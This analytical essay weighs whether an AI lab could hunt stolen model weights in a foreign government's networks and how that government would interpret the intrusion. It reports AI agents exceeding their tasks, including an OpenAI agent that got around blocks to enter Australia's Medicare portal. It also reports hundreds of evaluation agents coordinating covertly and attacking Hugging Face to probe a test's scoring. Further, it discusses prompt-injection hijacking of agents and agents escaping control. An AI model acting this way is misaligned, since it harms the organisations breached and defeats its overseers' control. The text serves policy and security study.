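Developers already compress models by up to about four times, but they need the compressed model to run efficiently, while a thief only needs to be able to restore it later. Brown and colleagues compressed a small open model about 16 times, then restored it with extra training on about 0.01% as much text as its developers had originally used. Its score on a standard test of knowledge fell by only 1.6%. The researchers think larger models might be compressible by 100 times or more, though their evidence is less direct. The example model would shrink to 125 gigabytes if compressed 16 times and to 20 gigabytes if compressed 100 times.

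### Finding the copy and identifying it

| Aim | Access the lab would need | What the network's owner might see |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the copy | A view of stored files, or of what the AI hardware is running | Unfamiliar logins on many machines and searches through storage |
| Confirm that it is the lab's model | Permission to read the files or question the model | Somebody opening or copying parts of an AI model, or sending it odd requests |
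| Watch how it is used | Lasting access to requests and answers | An implant or a misused account, and copies of officials' work leaving the network |
| Delete or disable it | Permission to change or erase files and backups, or to stop machines | Missing or damaged files, and systems that fail |

A running copy is easier to find than a stored one, because a large model needs dozens of powerful chips working together and a government has a limited number of such clusters. A stored copy could be on almost any server, or on a disk that isn't connected to a network. But to inspect the clusters, the lab would have to enter some of the government's most valuable computers, which might also be used for weapons research or intelligence analysis.

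Government networks contain many large files, such as satellite images, video, databases and backups, so a 2-terabyte file of weights might not stand out. The thief might also have encrypted the weights, renamed them, split them up or left them compressed. A search by size would therefore turn up many files unrelated to AI. To an engineer reading the logs, the search would look like an intruder inventorying the government's storage, which a spy or a saboteur might also do.

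The lab might instead search more narrowly, looking only for the file formats that developers use for models or testing each file for a pattern specific to its own model. An engineer who recovered the search tool could then work out what the intruder was looking for. But a foreign intelligence service trying to steal the government's own models would search for the same formats, and so would an attacker trying to disable them. A test for one particular model would point more clearly to the lab that made it, but it would not show whether the lab meant to report the copy, study it or destroy it.

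Once it had found a likely file, the lab would need to confirm that the model was its own. If the copy was unaltered, the lab could do this easily by comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the checksum of the original. But compressing the weights or training the model further would change the numbers, so the checksums would no longer match.

Brown and colleagues tested forensic watermarks, which could help in such cases. The developer hides a pattern among the weights so that it can later prove where a copy came from. In their tests, the method took few resources and was reasonably robust. However, the lab would need to have added the watermark before the theft and be able to read the suspect weights to look for it.

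The lab could instead question the model and compare its answers with the original's, but distillation makes this test unreliable. By mid-2026 the Chinese company Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its own models' reasoning, according to the September advisory. A model trained on Claude's outputs might answer much as Claude does without containing any of its weights. A lab that relied on the answers could accuse a government of a theft that never happened, or delete the wrong model.

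Reading the weights would be the safer test, but it would make the lab look more like a thief. The network's owner would see a foreign intruder opening a government AI model's files and perhaps copying parts of them, and a spy stealing the model would leave much the same traces.

### Watching the model at work

A lab might leave the copy alone for a while to learn what the government was doing with it. Hackers might be using the model to write malicious code, for example, or the government might have passed it to other countries. The lab could then warn likely victims, which would make the intrusion defensive in Buchanan's sense.

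But to learn how the government uses the model, the lab has to read what officials ask it. If diplomats use the model to summarise cables, the lab will read those cables. In a military system, the requests might contain troop positions, target lists or estimates of an enemy's strength. Collecting them is military espionage even if the lab only wants to know whether anyone is misusing its model. The lab could promise to discard whatever it didn't need, but somebody would first have to look at the material to decide what to keep.

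A stolen model could well end up in such a system. Just Security discusses the concern that capabilities extracted from American models could reach China's armed forces and intelligence services through military-civil fusion, a policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations. If a military hacking unit stole the weights, the military would have them from the start.

Watching would also take longer than the other aims, giving the government more time to discover the lab. The formula for the thief's transfer also applies to the lab. With a 1% chance of discovery per day, an intruder who stayed for a year would go unnoticed only about 3% of the time. At 0.1% per day, the figure would be about 69%. Nobody knows the real rate, and it surely varies between networks, but a lab that planned to watch for months would have to expect that the government might find it.

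### Deleting or disabling the model

To delete the copy, the lab would need an account with permission to erase files on the government's storage system. Such an account can often erase other files there too, such as personnel records or maps. The lab would also have to find and delete the backups, because otherwise the government could restore the model. Hackers who want to cripple an organisation destroy its backups for the same reason.

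Even a lab that only wanted to protect its model would have to gain an attacker's ability to destroy data. It would have that ability as soon as it gained the necessary permissions, even if it never deleted anything. The more carefully it prepared to remove every copy, the more of the government's data it would be able to destroy. Its preparations would resemble those for the data-wiping attacks on Aramco and Sony, although it would intend to erase only one model.

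The lab might instead try to limit the damage by disabling the copy, for example by altering enough of the weights to make the model useless. This would leave other files alone, but if the model kept running and gave poor answers, officials might rely on them before anyone noticed. Shutting down the machines that run the model would be easier to notice but would also stop any other work they were doing.

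If the model runs inside a military system, disabling it is an attack on that system. Suppose an air force uses the model to sort radar reports. If the lab deletes the model, the officers on duty lose a tool they depend on. The lab might see this as recovering stolen property, but the military effect would be the same as sabotage by an enemy.

The lab might not know that deleting the weights would cause such an effect. Several systems can use the same stored copy, and someone who found it on a storage server might not see all of them. For example, a translation office and an air defence unit might use the same copy at different times of day. To find out, the lab would have to explore the network further, collecting more military information before it could decide whether deletion was safe.

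### How much would the lab gain?

Deletion helps much less if another copy survives. Copying 2 terabytes costs very little, and a government that stole a model would have good reason to make several copies. Suppose it has five, and the lab has an 80% chance of finding and erasing each one, independently of the others. The chance of erasing all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With ten copies, it falls to about 11%.

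Those figures overstate what the lab could achieve. A copy on a disconnected disk in a safe would survive anything the lab did online. Compression makes such a copy easier to hide, since at 20 gigabytes the example model would fit on a cheap memory stick. The lab also wouldn't know how many copies there were, so it could never be sure that it had deleted them all. If the government noticed that one copy had disappeared, it would probably move the others somewhere safer.

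Deletion could still delay the thieves. If the lab acted within hours of the theft, before they had made more copies, deletion might even leave them without the model. Later, it might interrupt an operation that depended on the model. Newer models usually overtake the leading ones within months, so even a short delay could use up much of a stolen model's useful life. But for the same reason, a stolen model loses value even if the lab does nothing.

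If the lab found the copy, it could show its own government who had the weights, which might support sanctions or criminal charges, and it could warn others about what the thief could now do. It would not usually need to enter the thief's network to learn how the theft happened, because the best evidence of that is in the lab's own records. The lab could learn more about how the model was being used by watching the copy than by any other approach, but it would be spying on a government for as long as it watched.

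For most thefts, the lab would probably gain too little from deleting the weights to justify acquiring the power to destroy a government's data. The case for deletion would be strongest if the model were very dangerous and the lab could reach it before the copies multiplied, but the lab would then have the least time to check which systems depended on the model.

An American company would probably also be breaking the law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids unauthorised access to computers, including many abroad, and has no exception for victims recovering or deleting stolen data. It does exempt lawfully authorised work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so a lab that wanted its weights pursued would have to ask the government to do it.

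## How did governments react when AI labs' agents entered their systems in 2026?

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website and read files that were not public. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, for example by searching the web and running programs. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the intrusion, and the agent was not looking for stolen weights. But Australian officials still had to decide how to interpret an American AI lab's presence in their systems, as a foreign ministry would if a lab pursued its stolen weights into that country's networks. The officials were angry with the company but gave little sign of suspecting the American government.

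### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent got into a separate portal, run by the agency Services Australia, where researchers look up aggregate statistics about the scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal and got in early on 19 June (18 June in the United States).

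The agent read parts of the portal's internal files, listed others and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, deleted data or kept a way back in.

Services Australia did not notice the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI found it during a review of its agents' past activity, which it began after other agents broke into the technology company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but they did not discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays Guardian Australia's reporting.

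OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Staff at Services Australia saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. That day the agency reported it to the cyber centre of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's counterpart to the NSA, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email. So even a company that wanted to explain itself to a friendly government took more than a week to reach that government's leaders.

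### How officials explained the intrusion

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. He called it "obviously unacceptable" and said the agent had found a way around blocks meant to stop it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Marles said the agent had come to the portal for ordinary statistics and decided to "scale the fence" when it was refused some information, but he called the impact "relatively minor". Both men described an agent that went too far while doing a research task.

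The government's language later became harsher. A November media release referred to "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The release used "infiltrated", a word that would suit a spy, for software that had escaped its makers' control.

In the remarks that these outlets quote, no minister suggested that Washington had sent the agent or had received what it collected. Albanese said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Altman. *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, alleges no American government role either, although Russia would have had a motive to embarrass the United States in front of an ally. A single article is weak evidence of what Russian officials believed, and even weaker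 evidence of what they would have believed if the agent had entered a Russian system.

Australian officials appear to have relied largely on OpenAI for what they said about the agent's purpose. ASD's forensic investigators could look for traces of what the agent had opened or changed, but its instructions were on OpenAI's computers. The evidence fit the company's account, since the portal held little that a foreign intelligence service would want and the agent apparently left nothing behind that would let it return.

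An analyst who had found the same traces in June, without OpenAI's email, would have had more trouble working out the intruder's purpose. Somebody had failed to get health data from one public body, forced a way into another and created a file on its server. The file might have been a harmless by-product of the agent's search, but an intruder who wanted to alter or destroy data might also begin by checking whether they could create a file on the server. The analyst could also reasonably have suspected a criminal hunting for medical records. They would probably have considered it less likely that an AI model was looking up statistics for a test.

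The government was still learning the extent of the incident two weeks after its first public explanation, even though OpenAI was cooperating. In September Marles said the agent's contacts with three other Australian government websites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But according to the later timeline, the agent had tried to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website. By early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

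### The hearing in Sydney

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into AI on 6 October and began by apologising. Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated", and agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email.

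Committee members asked why the company had waited. Kwon said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He added that his colleagues had seen the matter as technical and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The company would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident. Kwon said it had also begun to monitor models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

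OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data to find out what its agents had done, using around 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had by then informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website.

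The review matters for any government that finds an AI lab's software in its network, because the obvious first step would be to ask the lab. If Australia had discovered the breach in early July and asked OpenAI whether it was responsible, the company might have sincerely said no. If Australia had later found proof that OpenAI was responsible, it would probably have concluded that the company had lied.

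Kwon also said that people could intentionally use agents to do such things, "which we're not going to do", though others might. A lab that pursued its stolen weights into a government network would be doing what he ruled out.

### New rules, but no penalty

On 10 November, Albanese's government published the 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned into the incident. It accepted all of them but withheld the full report. Albanese suggested the report was withheld for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The report may therefore contain doubts or suspicions that ministers did not voice in public.

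The Australian government plans to create an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties, and to introduce legislation in 2027. It intends to require AI companies to report incidents in which their models misbehave or break into computers. Until then reporting is voluntary, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report. The review also proposed considering protections for companies that report incidents, including near misses.

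Another recommendation is that officials consider a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent". It would apply to a company whose model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. As described, the offence depends on the company's precautions, so prosecutors might not need to establish why the model acted or whether anyone meant it to. A rule that put certain systems off limits to foreign governments would have the same advantage.

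OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a page on the news aggregator Head Topics. Reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law, but he did not answer directly. He again called the direct implications of the breach minor, though he warned that a similar incident "in other areas" might be more serious.

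The Australian government had other reasons to keep the dispute small. It wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, and Marles said the country had to engage with the leading developers to have any influence over the technology. The government was already in a dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic over copyright, having refused to exempt them from laws that restrict what they can train their models on. The tabled messages show that some government staff were worried about publicity, because OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. A government that feared an attack would have had more pressing concerns.

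### American government websites

On 25 September, the day after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also approached American government websites. *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026), an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek, says the agents had interacted with several of them "in unexpected ways". Altman said the company was still reviewing how its agents used the internet during training and testing.

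Former officials had already warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude into government systems without anyone intending it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*).

An American agency that learns of such an incident has an easier problem than a foreign agency does. Once it knows that the software came from OpenAI, it has little reason to suspect a hostile state, and the company is subject to American courts and regulators. The disclosure still supports the innocent explanation of the Australian case. If the US government had been using OpenAI's agents to spy on its allies, the company's agents would have had no obvious reason to probe American government websites too.

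### How investigators learned what the Hugging Face agents wanted

The July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, shows that establishing an agent's motive can take a lot of evidence. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face could examine what the intruders had done to its machines, but that evidence was unlikely to show that they were taking a test.

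The agents were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation in late August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal its answers.

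METR could draw that distinction because it had the agents' messages to one another and their written reasoning. Hugging Face might have seen an agent looking for the answers and an agent studying the scoring open many of the same files. Even with its extra evidence, METR said only what "seemed" to be the case. It was right to be careful, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably explain why it acted.

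A foreign government that caught an AI lab's agent would not have such records unless the lab handed them over. It might recover the agent's tools, or any fragments of its instructions left on the machines. But agents can keep their reasoning on their owner's computers, and the government would have little reason to trust records selected by the company that had just broken into its network.

### How a rival's military network would differ

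The mild Australian reaction came in circumstances that a lab pursuing stolen weights could not count on.

| | The Medicare breach | Pursuit of weights into a rival's military network |
|---|---|---|
| **Relations with the United States** | Close ally | Rival |
| **System entered** | Civilian portal for aggregate statistics | Military computers, perhaps with secret plans or control of forces |
| **How the government found out** | The company told it | Probably by finding the intruder itself |
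| **Who decided on the intrusion** | Nobody; the agent exceeded its task | The lab |
| **Evidence of purpose** | The company's account and testimony, alongside forensic traces | Mostly traces on the machines |

A rival's military network would lack the first two Australian advantages, the alliance and the civilian setting. Australia's cyber agency works closely with the NSA and had joined it in the 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon, so Australian officials had long trusted American agencies with their country's security. The portal's statistics were also almost no use to an enemy. If the agent had read the same number of files on an air defence server, officials could not have called the breach minor, whatever the agent had been looking for.

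Disclosure would be unlikely in a rival's network, at least at first. OpenAI could write to Services Australia without harming its operation because its agent had finished its task months before. A lab still searching for copies of its model would give the thieves time to hide them if it announced itself. The rival would therefore be more likely to discover the intrusion on its own, and would then have to ask whether the lab was working for the American government.

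Australia trusted the United States and the portal was not critical, so Buchanan's theory would predict the calm that followed. But Lindsay doubts that intrusions lead to escalation and would also have predicted calm. The case therefore does little to settle their disagreement, which is about rivals in a crisis.

The incidents may still change how a rival government interprets the next intrusion. Before 2026, a government that found an American company's software breaking into a server had little reason to suspect an accident. Governments now know that AI agents sometimes break into their systems without orders, which makes an innocent explanation more believable but also gives an excuse to any lab or intelligence service that breaks in on purpose.

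## What could the target infer from finding the lab in its network?

Suppose security officers at a foreign military computing centre find an AI agent searching their storage for AI models. It tests each file for a pattern that only one American lab's models contain. The officers need to know who sent the agent, on whose behalf and for what purpose.

The target could get one of these answers right and another wrong. The Australian government knew whose agent had entered the Medicare portal because OpenAI had told it, but nobody at OpenAI had ordered the intrusion. In Solar Sunrise, American officials suspected a state before they identified the intruders, who turned out to be teenagers working for no state. A foreign ministry might correctly trace an agent to a lab, wrongly conclude that the CIA had sent it, and so misjudge its purpose.

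### Who is it?

The agent's test for one lab's models would be the best clue to the sender, because few besides that lab have a reason to look for them. But a foreign intelligence service with its own copy of the model might be able to write a similar test, perhaps to make the lab look responsible.

The model that drives the agent is a weaker clue. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) recounts Anthropic's assessment, made with "high confidence", that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code tool against technology firms and government agencies. A victim that blamed Anthropic because it recognised Claude would have accused the wrong party.

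Attackers can also run their agents on models they have no right to use. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attack tool found it and sent it their agent's full instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. Hackers who use exposed models this way stay anonymous, and the owner pays the bill. Anyone who obtained a copy of the lab's stolen weights could also use its model in an intrusion without the lab knowing.

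The target also can't identify the sender from the hacking tools. Google's analysts have seen criminals and suspected Chinese spies use the same freely available attack agents, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Developers released these agents for authorized network security testing.

Investigators often identify a hacking group by the techniques it prefers and the order in which it uses them. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could imitate these habits. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the published profiles of five groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean) and had it attack two simulated networks that other AI agents defended. In all ten attacks on a company network, the agents broke in and took over at least two machines. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques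 they used there matched the profile of the group they were imitating.

The researchers conclude that an investigator could plausibly mistake such agents for the real groups. The matching figures only partly support this, because hacking groups share many techniques and a real investigator would look at more than a list of them. Some of the researchers also work for a company that supplies AI for cyber security. One of their findings even suggests that a model might have a distinctive pattern of behavior. In eight of the ten company attacks, the agents took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to send commands, although none of the five profiles called for this. An investigator who noticed such a pattern might be able to identify the model but not who was running it.

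The agents did much worse against the simulated military network, where all ten attacks failed or ended in stalemate. If real military networks are as hard to enter, a lab that sent agents into one would run a considerable risk of discovery.

Lohn points out that some clues would survive even if AI carried out an entire attack. Investigators could still ask who had a motive, who owned the servers that controlled the agent and what the suspects' leaders had said to each other. A foreign intelligence service might be able to find out what a lab's leaders had said. Without such help, the officers would be like the system owner described in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), who has a record of an agent's requests but cannot see who deployed it.

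The officers might therefore conclude that the lab was probably responsible, mainly because of what the agent was looking for. But once the theft was known, the lab's motive would be easy to guess, so anyone impersonating the lab would know what to search for.

### For whom does it act?

Nina Kollars raises this problem in her review of Buchanan's book, part of a set of reviews by Joseph Nye and colleagues. In the usual security dilemma, she writes, states are unsure of each other's intentions and of how well the technology will perform. With hacking, they are also unsure how closely the intruder is tied to the state. Her example is WannaCry, malicious software that locked hospital computers in 2017 and demanded payment. Investigators reportedly traced it to a group affiliated with North Korea, but Kollars asks how far the government had directed an attack meant to make money. In his introduction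 to the reviews, Nye mentions Chinese hackers who worked for the army during office hours and for themselves in the evening.

Kollars thinks this doubt could lead a government that discovers an intrusion not to escalate, because the culprit could be a person or an organisation rather than the foreign state that benefits. She suggests that considering such actors might help explain why the predicted cyber wars between great powers have not happened.

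An AI lab fits her argument well. It is a private company with its own reason to want the weights back, and the American government might not know about the pursuit. A foreign leader who retaliated against American forces could start a conflict with a government that had no part in the intrusion, so the leader would have reason to wait or to direct any response at the company.

Kollars offers this as a subject for further research and does not describe a case in which such doubt stopped a government from escalating. Solar Sunrise supports her only partly, because American officials held back but still suspected Iraq, which they were already preparing to fight. Doubt about who directs an intruder may restrain leaders who have no suspect in mind, but those who already have an enemy may assume it is responsible. Kollars notes that an aggressive state could direct an attack and then plausibly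 deny it, and a target that knows this will give less weight to an intruder's distance from the state.

A suspicious analyst in Beijing or Moscow could find many links between the labs and the American government. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and Anthropic from American intelligence agencies. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice the CIA's deputy director. OpenAI says that it provides models to NATO's communications agency for protecting allied networks, and that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month for this. OpenAI also supported a 2026 exercise in which participants built AI agents for cyber operations, and Ukraine's digital ministry uses its tools to defend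 civilian infrastructure. When the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September, they were defending Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports. China rejected such claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese developers, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

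These links are weak evidence that the government ordered any particular intrusion. Anthropic's recruits watch its own staff for signs of spying, and OpenAI describes its work for NATO and Ukraine as defensive. The links would also exist whether the lab had acted alone or on orders, so they do little to show which it did. They do make it more plausible that the government could call on the lab, so an analyst might reasonably start with a higher estimate of state direction.

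The better argument for state direction is that a lab acting alone would probably be breaking American law. The foreign analyst might reason that a large company would be unlikely to take such a risk without the government's permission, and so see the intrusion itself as a sign of permission. That inference would be sensible, but it would be wrong if the lab had acted alone.

A Chinese official who knows that private firms hack for the Chinese state may well expect American firms to hack for the US government. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the members of QTFY, the group that targeted NASA and the US Senate, worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army.

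In his reply to Kollars, Buchanan is more sceptical than she is about the power of private hackers, because governments have means that no individual could acquire. In 2015, for example, China used its internet censorship system to attack GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An official who accepted this view would have a further reason to suspect that a state was behind a sophisticated intrusion. The argument is weaker for the leading AI labs of 2026 than it was in 2018, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any government's help.

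If the target assumes that the US government directed the intrusion, it no longer has the doubt that Kollars describes, and so loses one reason to hold back. But it might also become more cautious. A government can punish a foreign company fairly safely, by banning its products, charging its staff or hacking it in return, while punishing the United States could bring a much stronger response. The assumption therefore makes the intrusion look more threatening and retaliation look more dangerous. Which matters more would depend on whether the target thought an attack was coming.

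State direction is also a matter of degree. The American government might have ordered the pursuit, approved it, known about it and done nothing to stop it, or known nothing. Even in the last case, it could learn of the lab's access later and ask to use it, much as Volt Typhoon took over access that another group had gained. An officer who correctly concluded that the lab was acting alone therefore still couldn't rule out the government using the same access a month later.

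The agent might also be acting for nobody. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) considers how investigators could trace an AI agent that had escaped human control. Such an agent has no ideology or associates to investigate, but it can be traced to the lab that built it, at least until it acquires its own computers. The officers could then identify the right lab but wrongly conclude that someone there had sent the agent. Lohn adds that attackers may be able to take over other people's AI agents, for example by planting hidden instructions in material the agents read. The lab's agent could therefore be working for someone else.

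### What does it want?

Whether the officers think of the innocent explanation depends on whether they know about the theft. If a military hacking unit stole the weights, its commanders would understand at once why the lab might come looking. But the officers who guard an air defence network may know only that their headquarters supplied an AI model, and may believe that a domestic company built it.

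The people who know about the theft also have reasons to keep quiet. They may want to protect their methods, or to avoid admitting to their colleagues that a prized system is a copy. So the officers assessing the intrusion may never learn about the theft, even though knowing about it would make the intrusion look less alarming. During a crisis, a report that an American intruder can delete files on a military network might reach the defence minister before anyone from the hacking unit hears of it.

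Officers who do know about the theft would still have to find out whether the lab meant to locate, identify, watch or delete the copy. They would also have to consider that American intelligence knows about the theft too, and that searching for the missing model would be an excellent excuse for a spy or saboteur to be in the network.

### A worked example

Bayes's rule can show how the same evidence might lead to different conclusions. Suppose the officers consider three explanations: the lab is recovering its model on its own, the American state is spying, or the American state is preparing an attack under the lab's cover. They have found that the intruder searched for model files and gained the ability to delete files.

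All the numbers below are assumed for illustration, and nobody has measured them. The rows for the two signs give the probability of seeing each sign if that column's explanation is true.

| Calm period | Recovery by the lab alone | State espionage | State attack preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Search for model files | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Power to delete files | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
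| The three multiplied | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.048 |
| Probability after both signs | about 63% | about 9% | about 28% |

A lab would nearly always search for model files, while a state would do so less often because it has many other things to look for. A saboteur usually needs the power to delete, a spy seldom does, and a lab might need it or might only want to find and watch the copy. The products add up to 0.171, and dividing each by this total gives the last row. Recovery is 0.108 / 0.171, or about 63%.

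The search alone would reduce the probability of attack preparation from 30% to about 15%, but the power to delete would then raise it to 28%. Most of the rise in the probability of recovery is matched by a fall in the probability of espionage.

Now suppose the officers find the same two signs during a crisis with the United States. Even before weighing the signs, they would think an attack much more likely and a private recovery much less likely.

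| Crisis | Recovery by the lab alone | State espionage | State attack preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| The prior multiplied by the same likelihoods | 0.027 | 0.0105 | 0.096 |
| Probability after both signs | about 20% | about 8% | about 72% |

Together, the signs still favour recovery over attack preparation by more than three to one. But attack preparation was twelve times as likely as recovery before the officers considered the signs, so it remains more likely afterwards. The officers would be reasoning correctly in both periods, and the lab would have behaved the same way in each.

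If the officers do not know that their model is stolen, this could affect their estimate about as much as a crisis would. Suppose that in a calm period they therefore give recovery by a lab a prior of only 0.01, espionage 0.62 and attack preparation 0.37, which keeps the last two in nearly the same proportion as before. The probability of attack preparation after both signs is then about 71%. If the hacking unit told them about the theft, that probability could fall to 28%.

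The calculation assumes that the two signs are independent for a given purpose. In practice, an intruder may need an administrator's account to search a whole storage system, and such an account often includes the power to delete files. If 40% of the spies who search for model files gained that power, rather than 10%, and the other numbers stayed the same, the probability of attack preparation would fall to about 22% in the calm period and 58% in the crisis. The officers could infer less from an intruder's ability to delete files, because spies would often have it too.

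The officers should also doubt the 0.2 likelihood that an attacker would search for model files. That figure might suit a saboteur who wants only to reach the controls, but one using the lab as cover would have good reason to imitate it. If that saboteur searched for model files as reliably as the lab does, with a likelihood of 0.9, the probability of attack preparation in the calm period would rise from 28% to about 64%. Searching for files is easy, so an officer who suspects deception should give the search little weight.

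The three explanations leave out others, including a recovery that the American government had approved, an agent acting without orders and a third country posing as the lab. Adding them would spread the probability across more explanations and require more guesses about priors, and the two tables already show how much the results depend on such guesses.

### When would a response be worth it?

The officers' superiors have to decide what to do with a probability of 28% or 72%. They can make two mistakes. They might respond to an attack that nobody was preparing, which has a cost *C*, or they might ignore a real threat and suffer a loss *L*. If *p* is the probability of attack preparation, the expected cost of responding is (1 − *p*) × *C* and the expected cost of ignoring the intruder is *p* × *L*. Responding is the better choice when:

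*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equally when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The earlier calculation about striking first included the cost of using force whether or not the target was right. Here *C* is only the cost of a response that turns out to be needless.

| Loss from ignoring a real threat | Respond when *p* is above | Calm period (28%) | Crisis (72%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of *C* | 80% | Don't respond | Don't respond |
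| Equal to *C* | 50% | Don't respond | Respond |
| Four times *C* | 20% | Respond | Respond |

When the loss is four times the cost, the government should respond even in the calm period, although it thinks the lab is probably just recovering its model. A government can have reason to respond to an attack it considers unlikely if the loss would be large enough.

However, the possible responses differ widely, and each has its own *C*. Disconnecting the intruder does little harm if the lab was harmless, so disconnection would make sense at almost any probability. If its *C* were a nineteenth of the possible loss, the threshold would be 5%. Retaliating against American forces could do more harm than it was meant to prevent, which would put the threshold well above 50%. A government could therefore reasonably use the same estimate to justify disconnecting the intruder and raising its alert level,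 but not retaliating.

Kollars's argument is a reason for a higher *C* in this rule. If the American government had no part in the intrusion, retaliation would make an enemy of a state that was not attacking. Because of that possibility, the target should require a higher probability before it retaliates, but not before it disconnects the intruder. This reason for caution doesn't apply if the target is sure that the government directed the intrusion.

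Like the earlier rule, this one assumes that a response would fully prevent the loss. It also leaves out the option to wait, which is most valuable when new evidence could move *p* across the threshold.

### Questioning a captured agent

Lohn suggests that a captured AI agent could give defenders evidence that older intrusions did not. Analysts can tell from an ordinary implant's code what it can do, but seldom when its owners would choose to use it. If the intruder had left that decision to the agent, analysts could question it or test its behavior, and might learn under what conditions it would damage the network.

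The officers could put the captured agent in a replica of their network and vary the circumstances. They could see whether it deleted only copies of the lab's model and what it did if a war seemed to have started. If it did no other damage in 100 independent runs of one scenario, they could be about 95% confident that it would do such damage in less than 3% of such runs.

Investigators have already recovered much of the evidence they would need from real attacks. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, obtained transcripts from an agent that a Chinese-linked espionage group had used. The transcripts show a human operator stepping in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. The instructions that reached Symantec's decoy stated the agent's aims, which included stealing databases and installing software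 that generates cryptocurrency for the attackers. In TechRadar's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense*, an executive of the Israeli company Dream says his researchers recovered the working files of agents that had attacked Asian governments. The agents had scored their confidence in each possible route before choosing one.

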